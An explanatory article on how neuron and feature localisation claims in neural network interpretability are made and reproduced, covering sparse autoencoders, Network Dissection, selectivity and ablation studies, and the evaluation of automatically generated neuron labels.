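# Reproducibility of neuron and feature localisation in neural network interpretability

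## Neurons, features and what it means to repeat a finding

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. Much of it consists of localisation, in which a researcher claims that a neuron, or some other small part of the network, represents a concept or produces a behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected the neurons of text-processing networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Those early studies were mostly descriptive. The survey also notes more recent calls for interpretability claims that other people can falsify and reproduce, which is a demanding standard for findings that began with someone looking through examples.

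Before anyone can repeat such a finding, they have to know exactly what the finding was, and that takes some vocabulary.

### Neurons, directions and features

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the output of earlier layers. A neuron is one position in this list, so "layer 4, neuron 212" refers to a single number that the network recomputes for each input.

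The activations at a layer can also be treated as a point in a space where each neuron is one axis. Any other direction in that space combines neurons in fixed proportions, and a researcher can measure how far the activations extend along it just as they would read a single neuron's activation. When a direction represents one property of the input, such as the text being in French, researchers call it a feature.

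One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) named this superposition and demonstrated it in very small networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why it is useful. Suppose two independent properties each occur in one input in a hundred, and a single number has to represent both. The network can raise the number for one property and lower it for the other. Reading positive values as the first property and negative values as the second then fails only when both occur at once and cancel out, which happens in one input in ten thousand.

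A neuron can also respond to more than one feature without superposition. Shi and colleagues describe two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, although the network has lost no information. A neuron's mixed responses may just mean that the researcher is looking along the wrong axes.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for finding better ones. It is a small extra network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write it in two lines, an encoder and a decoder:

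z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the list of activations at the chosen layer. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix of weights W_enc, adds a constant b_enc and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. Each entry of the result z is the strength of one feature on this input. The decoder adds the features back together to produce ĥ, the attempted copy of h. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ, usually with a penalty that keeps z sparse. In the main experiment of Gerasimov and colleagues, on the language model GPT-2, the dictionary held 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. Two autoencoders that differ only in their random seed can learn noticeably different dictionaries.

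It is not settled whether features have replaced neurons as the thing to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in the feed-forward blocks of language models give descriptions as sparse as those from SAE features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend treating the kind of unit as a separate hypothesis. A promising result with neurons does not establish that the network organises the task by neurons.

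### The steps of a localisation claim

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, reduce the core of the procedure to a formula that works for neurons, directions and SAE features alike. The unit is a function f(x) that gives an activation for each input x. The concept is a function c(x) that gives the probability that x shows the concept. The researcher runs both over a set of inputs, the probing dataset D, and labels the unit with the concept that matches best:

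ĉ = the concept c in the candidate list C that maximises sim(f, c; D)

where sim is some measure of agreement. The formula is short, but every symbol in it conceals a decision, and there are further decisions before and after it. An invented example brings them out. A team reports that neuron 212 in layer 4 of an image classifier detects birds. A second team that wants to check this has to know what the first team did at each of six steps.

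1. The first team chose a kind of unit: single neurons, in layer 4. The second team needs the exact network (its architecture, training data and saved weights) and the reason for picking that layer. A neuron in an image network also produces a value for every patch of the picture, so the second team has to know whether the first team averaged those values or took the largest.

2. Then came the inputs, 10,000 photographs of which 500 show a bird. The second team needs the photographs themselves or the rule for drawing them, the cropping and resizing, and the instructions for deciding what counts as a bird. A speck on the horizon? A weathercock? It also needs to know what the other 9,500 pictures show. If most of them are kitchens and offices, a neuron that responds to open sky will look like a bird detector.

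3. The team scored the units. The second team needs the measure of agreement and the number of neurons scored, because the best of 500 neurons will look better than a neuron somebody picked in advance.

4. It applied a cut-off, in fact two of them: the activation above which the neuron counts as "on" (here the top 5 per cent of its values) and the score above which a neuron counts as a find. The second team needs both numbers, and it helps to know whether the first team fixed them before or after seeing the results.

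5. The team named the unit. "Bird" won out over the other entries on a list of candidate concepts. The second team needs the list, the runner-up and its score, and the identity of whoever (or whatever model) proposed the label.

6. Last, the team tested the neuron by intervention, switching it off and counting how many birds the classifier still recognised. The second team needs the replacement value, the test pictures, the accuracy before and after, and whatever comparison the first team made with other neurons.

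Step 3 alone can change the conclusion about neuron 212. Say the neuron is on for 500 photographs, 300 of which show birds. If it also misses 200 of the 500 bird photographs, it is right about 9,600 photographs in 10,000, an accuracy of 96 per cent. A neuron that never switched on would reach 95 per cent. Jaccard similarity, which divides the overlap of two sets by the size of their union, gives 300 out of 700, or 0.43. Both figures are correct, but each alone gives quite a different impression of the neuron. Image researchers turned such measures into fixed scoring rules early on.

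Ablation, one of two techniques used in the sixth step, replaces a unit's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the classifier then misses birds it recognised before, the neuron contributed to recognising them.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher copies in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" to see which ones shift the answer towards "Paris".

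Either technique needs a control, because damaging any part of a network tends to make it somewhat worse at everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also ablate a random set of units, matched in number and type, and count only the difference between the two effects.

Some published reports leave out settings needed to repeat their experiments. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports an attempt to repeat, on openly available models, a well-known result about how a language model plans its rhymes. The original report gave neither the strength of the interventions nor the probabilities before intervention, and its figures were interactive graphics without a table of numbers, so the replication team had to reverse-engineer the missing parameters.

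### Re-runs, replications and generalisation tests

"Repeating" the bird finding could mean at least three things. A re-run repeats the analysis with the same network, photographs and code. It catches mistakes and missing files, and a finding that fails it is seriously in doubt. A replication repeats the procedure with new photographs, a new seed or a new team. A generalisation test checks whether the finding holds in another network, another kind of dataset (such as drawings) or another task.

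"Reproducibility" and "replicability" need a definition whenever they are used, because research communities use them in opposite senses. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted a large sample of publications by usage. Some authors treat the two words as synonyms. Of those who distinguish them, the larger group calls work reproducible when others can re-create its results from the original data and code, and uses "replication" for a new study that collects new data and reaches the same findings. This usage goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 required his doctoral students to organise their work so that a colleague could rebuild every figure with a single command. The other group swaps the two words. Barba traces the swap to a 2009 machine learning workshop paper, whose author gave little justification beyond finding it reasonable.

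The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society in computer science, adopted the swapped version in 2016 for the badges it awards to papers. It later switched the two terms to match the rest of science, as *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023) recounts. Under the revised definitions, set out in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), "replicability" requires a different team and a different experimental setup. "Replicable" in a 2017 computer science paper can therefore mean nearly the reverse of what it means in a 2021 paper.

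Interpretability research uses these terms inconsistently too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which evaluates interpretability studies by executing them, uses "reproducibility" both for whether the code runs properly and for whether an AI model in a fresh session can obtain the reported results without seeing the report. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) uses "conceptual replication" for checking whether earlier findings about language model training hold on a newer architecture, which is a generalisation test by the definitions above.

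Even with the terms fixed, researchers have to decide what counts as a successful replication. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) retrained one of its detectors with three new seeds, changed nothing else, and applied a declared rule for what would count as a replication. One seed passed. The other two did not contradict the original finding. One of the required tests needed at least ten usable cases, and those two seeds never supplied more than nine, so that test was inconclusive for both. For one of them, the remaining predictions all held. Reporting that two out of three seeds failed to replicate the finding would be correct under the rule but rather misleading.

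A neuron's index, such as 212, does not identify the same neuron in a network retrained from a new seed. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes the same point about attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one word to another. A head's place within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the head in that place to do the same job in another training run. Two components might instead count as "the same" because they do the same thing, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar moment in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights. Trott examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding word, in nine seeds of each of four model sizes. These heads tended to emerge after roughly 1,000 training steps, very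 consistently across seeds, but their positions varied a good deal more. Whether the finding replicates therefore depends on which kind of sameness the original claim was about, and many claims do not specify one.

### Detecting, changing, and being the only one

The statement "neuron 212 is the bird neuron" combines three claims: that the neuron detects birds, that changing it changes how the network deals with birds, and that no other unit would do as well. Each claim rests on different evidence and has a different chance of being reproduced.

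The first five steps of the procedure concern only detection. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe a language model that refuses some requests. If its activations at some layer predict which requests it will refuse, this shows that refusal can be read off from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models carried information about grammar that their task did not require.

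Intervention supports the stronger claim that changing the units changes the behaviour, for the inputs and kind of change tested. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues' results support the conclusion that editing the activations alters refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism or that the edit will still work against a new jailbreak.

Claiming to have found the units responsible for a behaviour is difficult mainly because the evidence has to exclude every other set of units. This property is known as identifiability, and an ablation excludes very few alternatives. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers who locate a set of components usually test whether it is sufficient for the behaviour and don't claim that it is the smallest such set. Some language models also have backup attention heads. When a researcher ablates a head that does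 a certain job, a backup that had been idle takes over much of the work. The original head then looks less important than it was, and the backup doesn't appear in the results unless someone looks for it.

Li and Subramani measured how far apart the second and third claims can be. They searched for circuits, the sets of components said to carry out a task, in five language models and on six tasks. Ablating a circuit built from attention heads and feed-forward blocks usually did more harm than ablating a matched random set, so the claim about change held up for most tasks. But with one of their two search methods, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task in the same model had a Jaccard similarity of just 0.23, compared with 0.56 for circuits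 that one of the methods found for two different tasks. When the units were individual neurons, the damage was much more specific to the task, but the similarity between the two methods' circuits was even lower, at 0.16.

Shi and colleagues grade claims about features more finely, in six levels that run from the mere presence of information to an account that predicts behaviour it was not fitted to. They add that meeting one level does not guarantee meeting the next, and replications support this. *Planning or Improvisation?* obtained the same shape of curve as the original study when intervening on open models, but none of its probes could find the features that the original study described as holding the planned rhyme.

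## Object detectors in image networks: from inspection to a scoring rule

The bird neuron in the previous section was invented, but researchers have made many similar claims about real image classifiers. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) studied two convolutional neural networks (CNNs) with the same architecture. One had learned to sort photographs from ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures, into 1,000 object categories. The other had learned to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network's training data had no labels for objects such as beds or lamps, yet some of its units appeared to respond to them.

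A unit in a convolutional layer is a small filter that the network applies at every position in the picture, and its activation map is the resulting coarse grid of values.

### Inspection by crowd workers

Zhou and colleagues ran 200,000 pictures through each network and kept the ones that activated each unit most. To find out which part of a picture mattered, they placed an 11-by-11-pixel patch at about 5,000 different positions on it and recorded how much the activation changed each time. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, the region that mattered was on average 72 pixels wide, although the architecture allowed up to 195.

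They then showed the 60 top pictures for each unit, with the strongly activating region picked out, to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker named what the pictures had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and put the theme into one of six groups ranging from simple colours to whole scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, they planted three pictures that did not belong. A unit's precision was the share of its pictures that fitted the theme. The analysis of themes kept units with a precision above 75 per cent, which were about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

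Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 15 responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to lamps, while 115 did not detect objects. The detected objects suited the task. The number of units per object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most useful one for recognising a scene, and only at 0.54 with how common it was. Many of the units also marked out their objects well in a separate set of pictures with hand-drawn outlines, which is better evidence that they detect those objects than the naming alone.

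The naming procedure had obvious gaps, though, for anyone trying to repeat it. The worker who proposed a theme also judged which pictures fitted it, so a loose theme such as "blue" could pass more easily than a precise one. Another worker might also choose a different word for the same unit. Workers judged only the 60 pictures that produced the strongest responses out of 200,000, or 0.03 per cent. A unit labelled "lamp" could therefore have a precision of 100 per cent and still fail to respond to most of the lamps in the collection.

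### Network Dissection

Three years later, a team that included most of the same people replaced the workers with a calculation. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated each unit as if it were a program for marking where one concept appears in an image, and scored how closely the marked area matched the area the concept covered. The method has five parts.

1. **The labelled images.** The team merged five existing datasets into one, called Broden, with about 1,200 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but a scene or texture label covers the whole picture. A concept needed at least ten pictures to be included.

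2. **The activation threshold.** Each unit k gets its own threshold T_k, set so that its activation exceeds T_k at 0.5 per cent of all positions in all the pictures.

3. **The enlarged map.** An activation map is much coarser than the labels (13 by 13 positions in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012 that many of these studies use). Bilinear interpolation fills in the values between the grid points until the map is as fine as the labels. Every pixel at or above T_k then counts as "on".

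4. **The overlap score.** For unit k and concept c, the score is the Jaccard similarity between the pixels where the unit is on, M_k(x), and the pixels with the label, L_c(x), with both counts added up over the pictures x:

   IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The sums include only pictures that have at least one label in the same category as c, because a picture from the textures dataset, for example, may contain a lamp that nobody outlined.

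5. **The cut-off.** A unit counts as a detector for c if the score is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the one with the highest score.

A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose birds cover 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a unit is on for 0.5 per cent of the pixels. The unit passes if just under 8 per cent of its "on" pixels fall on birds. That is about fifteen times the share expected by chance, so the unit responds to something related to birds, but more than nine tenths of the pixels it marks may show something else.

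The rule specified nearly everything a second team would need to repeat the analysis: the images, the candidate labels, both thresholds and the measure of agreement. Bau and colleagues also released their code and data. The rule did not, however, justify the particular values of the thresholds. Bau and colleagues report that a different cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable. It is therefore fairly safe to claim that one network has more detectors than another, but whether a given unit counts as one may depend on the cut-off.

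The activation threshold also limits which concepts a unit can be said to detect. If a concept covers 20 per cent of the pixels, as walls or sky might, a unit that is on for 0.5 per cent of the pixels can score at most 0.5/20, or 0.025, which is below the 0.04 cut-off even if every one of those pixels is sky. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) kept that cut-off but set the threshold at the top 1 per cent of activations, so the same unit could score 0.05 and count as a detector. It also replaced the human labels with the output of another network trained to outline objects, whose average overlap with human outlines was 23.4 per cent for objects. Two papers can therefore both report "detectors" according to Network Dissection but use different tests.

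The list of concepts also limits the method, because a unit that responds to something outside Broden will score badly however consistent it is. The overlap scores are subject to sampling error too, and Yan and colleagues have since derived bounds on that error.

Bau and colleagues tested the labels by asking crowd workers whether each one described most of a unit's top image patches. They included only units that people had already found interpretable. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by humans. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Some disagreements were about the level of description. For example, the method labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

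A fixed score also made it possible to test whether units were the right thing to label. Rotating the axes of activation space at random in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of the old ones, reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80 per cent. If interpretable directions were everywhere in that space, the number should have stayed about the same. The rotation destroyed no information, because a later layer could undo it. In that network, at least, individual units were unusually good directions for finding concept detectors.

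The team also retrained AlexNet three times from new random weights. Each run ended with similar accuracy and a similar number of detectors. These runs replicate the number of detectors, but they don't establish that the same concepts reappeared, let alone in the same places.

### One unit, several verdicts

Counting detectors still assumes that the score measures what people mean by "detector", and two reasonable scores can differ widely. Suppose 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show birds, are ranked by how strongly they activate a unit. The top 50 are all birds except the ninth, which is a toy kite, so precision over the top 50 is 49/50, or 98 per cent. Recall at perfect precision, the share of all the birds ranked above the first mistake, is only 8/100, or 8 per cent.

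Precision does not measure how the unit responds to the other 51 birds, so it would be the same if none of them activated the unit. Recall at perfect precision depends on the rank of a single picture. It would be 49 per cent with the kite in fiftieth place and zero with the kite in first place. A single mislabelled bird photograph could therefore ruin the score.

A third measure compares averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, borrowed it from neuroscience:

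selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is the mean over all other classes. Selectivity runs from 0, when the unit responds equally to every class, to 1, when it responds to only one. Suppose the bird pictures have a mean activation of 1.9 and the other 9,900 pictures have a mean of 0.1. Selectivity is then 1.8/2.0, or 0.9, which is close to the maximum. But the mean of 0.1 could come from 495 pictures with an activation of 2.0 and no activation in the rest. In that case, the pictures that activate the unit strongly would include nearly five times as many non-birds as birds.

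Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied these measures and several others to the same units in AlexNet. They used the 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly and about 5,200 units from its last three hidden layers. They calculated precision from each unit's top 60 pictures, as the crowd-worker study had done, but counted how many came from one ImageNet class instead of asking people for a theme. In the last hidden layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9 and 1,487 had a selectivity above 0.9, so researchers using the same cut-off could report very different numbers of detectors depending on the measure.

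Unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer responds to Monarch butterflies. One of the measures that Gale and colleagues took from signal detection is informedness, which is the share of Monarch pictures that activate the unit above a threshold minus the share of other pictures that do.

| Measure | What it compares | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Monarchs among the 60 strongest pictures | 0.98 |
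| Class selectivity | Mean activation for Monarchs and for everything else | 0.92 |
| Maximum informedness | Monarchs and other pictures above the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Recall at the top-60 threshold | Monarchs in the top 60, out of all 1,241 | 0.05 |

The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the Monarch pictures. There are also about 580 other pictures for every Monarch, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the Monarchs also lets in many more pictures of other things. Gale and colleagues report that over 99 per cent of the pictures above the best threshold are not Monarchs, though their other figures imply slightly less. They call this a false-alarm rate, which is easy to misread as meaning that nearly all non-Monarch pictures pass the threshold, when most fall below it.

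A different Monarch unit, number 255 in the next layer, had the highest recall at perfect precision of any unit examined, at 8 per cent, and a precision of 0.97. These figures are hard to reconcile. Eight per cent of 1,241 is about 99 pictures, so the top 60 should all have been Monarchs and the precision should have been 1. The mismatch doesn't threaten the general finding, and readers can spot it only because the paper defines its measures carefully.

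Gale and colleagues got yet another result when they generated artificial pictures that strongly activated each unit and asked volunteers whether the pictures had an object in common. At least 80 per cent of volunteers saw a common object for fewer than 5 per cent of the units in the two hidden layers tested. For one of these units, the volunteers answered "dogs". The photograph that activated this unit most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

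Gale and colleagues concluded that networks of this kind do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. Their tests included three units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus", reported in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the method. None reached a precision of 0.75, and one scored zero.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, partly because of the switch from themes to classes. A unit that responds to orange wings with black veins will miss Monarchs with folded wings and respond to other orange things, so it will fail as a Monarch detector even if it detects something narrower quite well. Gale and colleagues themselves say that unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs.

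The other reason is that the two camps set different standards. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues called unit 150 of a scene network an airplane detector, citing its balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent at telling airplanes from other objects in ImageNet. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, so this converts to an informedness of 0.71. The rejected butterfly unit scored 0.82, though the comparison slightly favours it because Gale and colleagues tested it on training pictures that the network had already classified correctly. The teams disagreed much less about how such units behave than about what should be called a detector, and Gale and colleagues concede that this is "a terminological point".

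### Do selective units matter?

None of these scores measures whether the network uses the unit. Morcos and colleagues tested that by setting units to zero one at a time and measuring how much worse the network did on new pictures. If the network relied most on selective units, removing them should have done the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A 50-layer network trained on ImageNet also gave no evidence that selective units matter more.

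They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying networks through such units may be misleading. They noted that they had tested selectivity for the classes the network was trained to output, not for features such as wheels or fur. A bed detector in a scene network is selective for this kind of feature.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations and got the same result for overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered a scene classifier's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a loss of 23 points on one of them lowers the average by only 0.06 points, so severe damage to a few classes barely changes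 overall accuracy. Selectivity was a good predictor of a unit's importance when importance was measured by the worst-hit class.

When a unit is removed, the worst-affected of 365 classes will always lose some accuracy, if only by chance. But chance would not explain why the affected classes were those the unit's label suggested. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls halved the accuracy on waterfalls and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing the ten most informative units for a class reduced accuracy on that class by more than 40 per cent on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference.

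The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues guarded against the selection problem by ranking units on the training pictures and measuring the effect of removing them on other pictures. It examined a scene classifier with 512 units in the last convolutional layer. Network Dissection had labelled the four most important units for "ski resort" as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 per cent, although accuracy over all scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6. When the researchers kept only those 20 units, accuracy on ski resorts was 77.7 per cent. Across all 365 classes, removing a class's top 20 units left accuracy at telling that class from the others at an average of 53.0 per cent.

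This is good evidence that a few units account for most of the layer's contribution to recognising a given scene. It is weaker evidence for the units' labels, because the researchers chose the units by how much removing them impaired recognition and looked up the labels afterwards.

A second experiment in the same study reversed the order, starting from the units' labels and predicting what the units would do. It used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces pictures instead of classifying them, trained on photographs of churches. The researchers chose the 20 units whose activations overlapped most with trees and switched them off. This removed 53.3 per cent of the tree pixels over 10,000 generated pictures and left the buildings standing, with walls and windows filled in where the trees had been. Forcing on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, but hardly ever to trees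 or the sky. This was a proper test of the labels, because switching off the "tree" units could have left the trees in place.

These results do not support the further claim that these units alone are responsible, since nearly half of the tree pixels remained. In a GAN trained on kitchens, one unit responded strongly to windows, but the network often produced large windows without activating it. Bau and colleagues inferred that other units could probably produce windows too.

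Selectivity and causal importance are therefore separate properties, as Hu and colleagues also conclude from the same pair of findings. The 2018 results on selectivity have been reproduced, but only for the outcome that the original experiment measured. Ablating a trained network also cannot settle whether it needed selective units to learn. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, makes this point and adds that redundancy between units can make ablation results misleading, as backup attention heads do in language models. Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training objective that raised or lowered selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity was important during the early epochs (passes through the training data), which ablation after training could not have revealed.

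### Claims that can fail

Much of this argument might have been shorter if the original claims had specified what would count against them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) uses research on single units as one of two cautionary cases. It argues that people who see a picture that strongly activates a unit are tempted to assume that the picture is typical of what the unit responds to, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that the whole network works the same way.

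Even the first assumption can fail. Ferenc Huszár gives the example of a unit that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A method that computes the "optimal" input for this unit may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the pictures that activate the unit in practice.

They want researchers to keep using intuition and pictures, but only as a source of hypotheses, each with a stated outcome that would refute it. "Neuron 212 represents birds" is too vague to refute. A testable version would be "Setting neuron 212 to zero lowers accuracy on bird pictures by at least five percentage points more than setting a random neuron in the same layer to zero." This specifies the intervention, the outcome, the comparison and the size of the effect. If an experiment found a difference of only one point, the claim would be wrong.

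The field has improved by this standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal work on the insides of networks more often proposes hypotheses that are at least weakly or moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, a fully falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. Researchers can write down the criteria before they start, but they have to find out whether the unit is stable.

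## Naming what a neuron responds to, and the error in the name

Network Dissection can only give a unit a label from a predefined list, a limit that can be removed by having a language model write the label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The whole procedure has three steps, and GPT-4 also helped to score the explanations.

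1. **Explain.** GPT-4 receives passages of text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), together with the neuron's activation on each token. It then writes a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, call the model in this role the explainer.

2. **Predict.** GPT-4 receives the explanation and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond to each token.

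3. **Compare.** The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

   score = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √( Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (s_i − s̄)² )

Here ā and s̄ are the averages of a and s. A score of 1 means that a and s rise and fall together exactly, and a score near 0 means that the explanation does not help predict the neuron's activation.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2024), AI Singapore's repost of OpenAI's announcement, reports that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by humans. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them. Only about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6 per cent, had an explanation that scored 0.8 or more.

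### Testing the best labels

A wrong label can still get a high score. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that the score came from only ten passages per neuron, five containing the tokens that activated it most and five chosen at random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labelled "the years 2000 and 2001", half of the label is wrong. The label can still get a perfect score, because the error will usually lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent.

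Huang and colleagues therefore looked for errors in a random sample of 300 of the 1,700 best labels. For each label, the language model GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron responded. To find errors of the opposite kind, the team searched a large collection of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid and discarded the wrong or ambiguous ones.

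On average, 64 per cent of the strings that fitted a neuron's label activated the neuron, and the label covered 50 per cent of the strings that activated it. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two figures, was 0.56. Random pairings of neurons and labels scored zero. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and also responded to part of a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

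These were the best labels by the method's own score, so the typical label is presumably worse. But the test was strict: it counted any activation above zero as a response, while Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a score above 0.8 meant that, according to GPT-4, the explanation covered most of the neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between F1 and the original score, but every label in the sample had scored between 0.8 and 1, and a range this narrow makes a correlation hard to detect.

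Combining several neurons with similar labels raised F1, but most of the gain did not depend on the labels. A simple classifier fitted to 16 such neurons reached 0.73, and one fitted to 16 random neurons reached 0.69.

Some of the trouble comes from vague wording. More than 30 per cent of the labels contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear, for example, whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella, so two teams could reasonably test this label on different strings and get different results. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for writing explanations.

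They also used activation patching to test whether the model uses the labelled neurons. If a neuron carries the year, for example, copying its value from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from "2024" to "2001".

The tests used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Huang and colleagues intervened on larger and larger groups of neurons, chosen at random, by GPT-4's labels and scores, or by how closely a neuron's activation tracked the relevant words. On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label had about as much effect as random ones. Choosing by labels about numbers worked better than chance, but far worse than choosing by activation. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons that tracked the words best accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, so influential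 neurons did exist, but choosing by label mostly missed them. Each concept had only two tasks, and a neuron with no effect in either might matter in another. But the team found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

### Which scores notice a wrong label

Many other scores have the same kind of weakness. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, wrote the evaluation methods of 19 studies in a common form: a list of the neuron's activations, a list marking which inputs fit the label, and a formula for comparing the two. This let them check whether each of 18 scores falls when the label gets worse.

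Their first illustration uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Active pictures that fit the label | Fitting pictures that are active | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and the second cannot distinguish it from "dog", which is too narrow. The image studies called the first measure precision and the second recall, and the same names apply below. Oikarinen et al. and Huang et al. swap the names because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Anyone comparing "precision" across papers on neurons has to check which measure each paper uses the word for.

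Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two general tests. The missing labels test starts with the correct label for a neuron and deletes half of its marks at random, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test adds marks at random until there are twice as many, which makes the label too broad. To pass each test, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of neurons. It had to pass both on real units from image and language models and on idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

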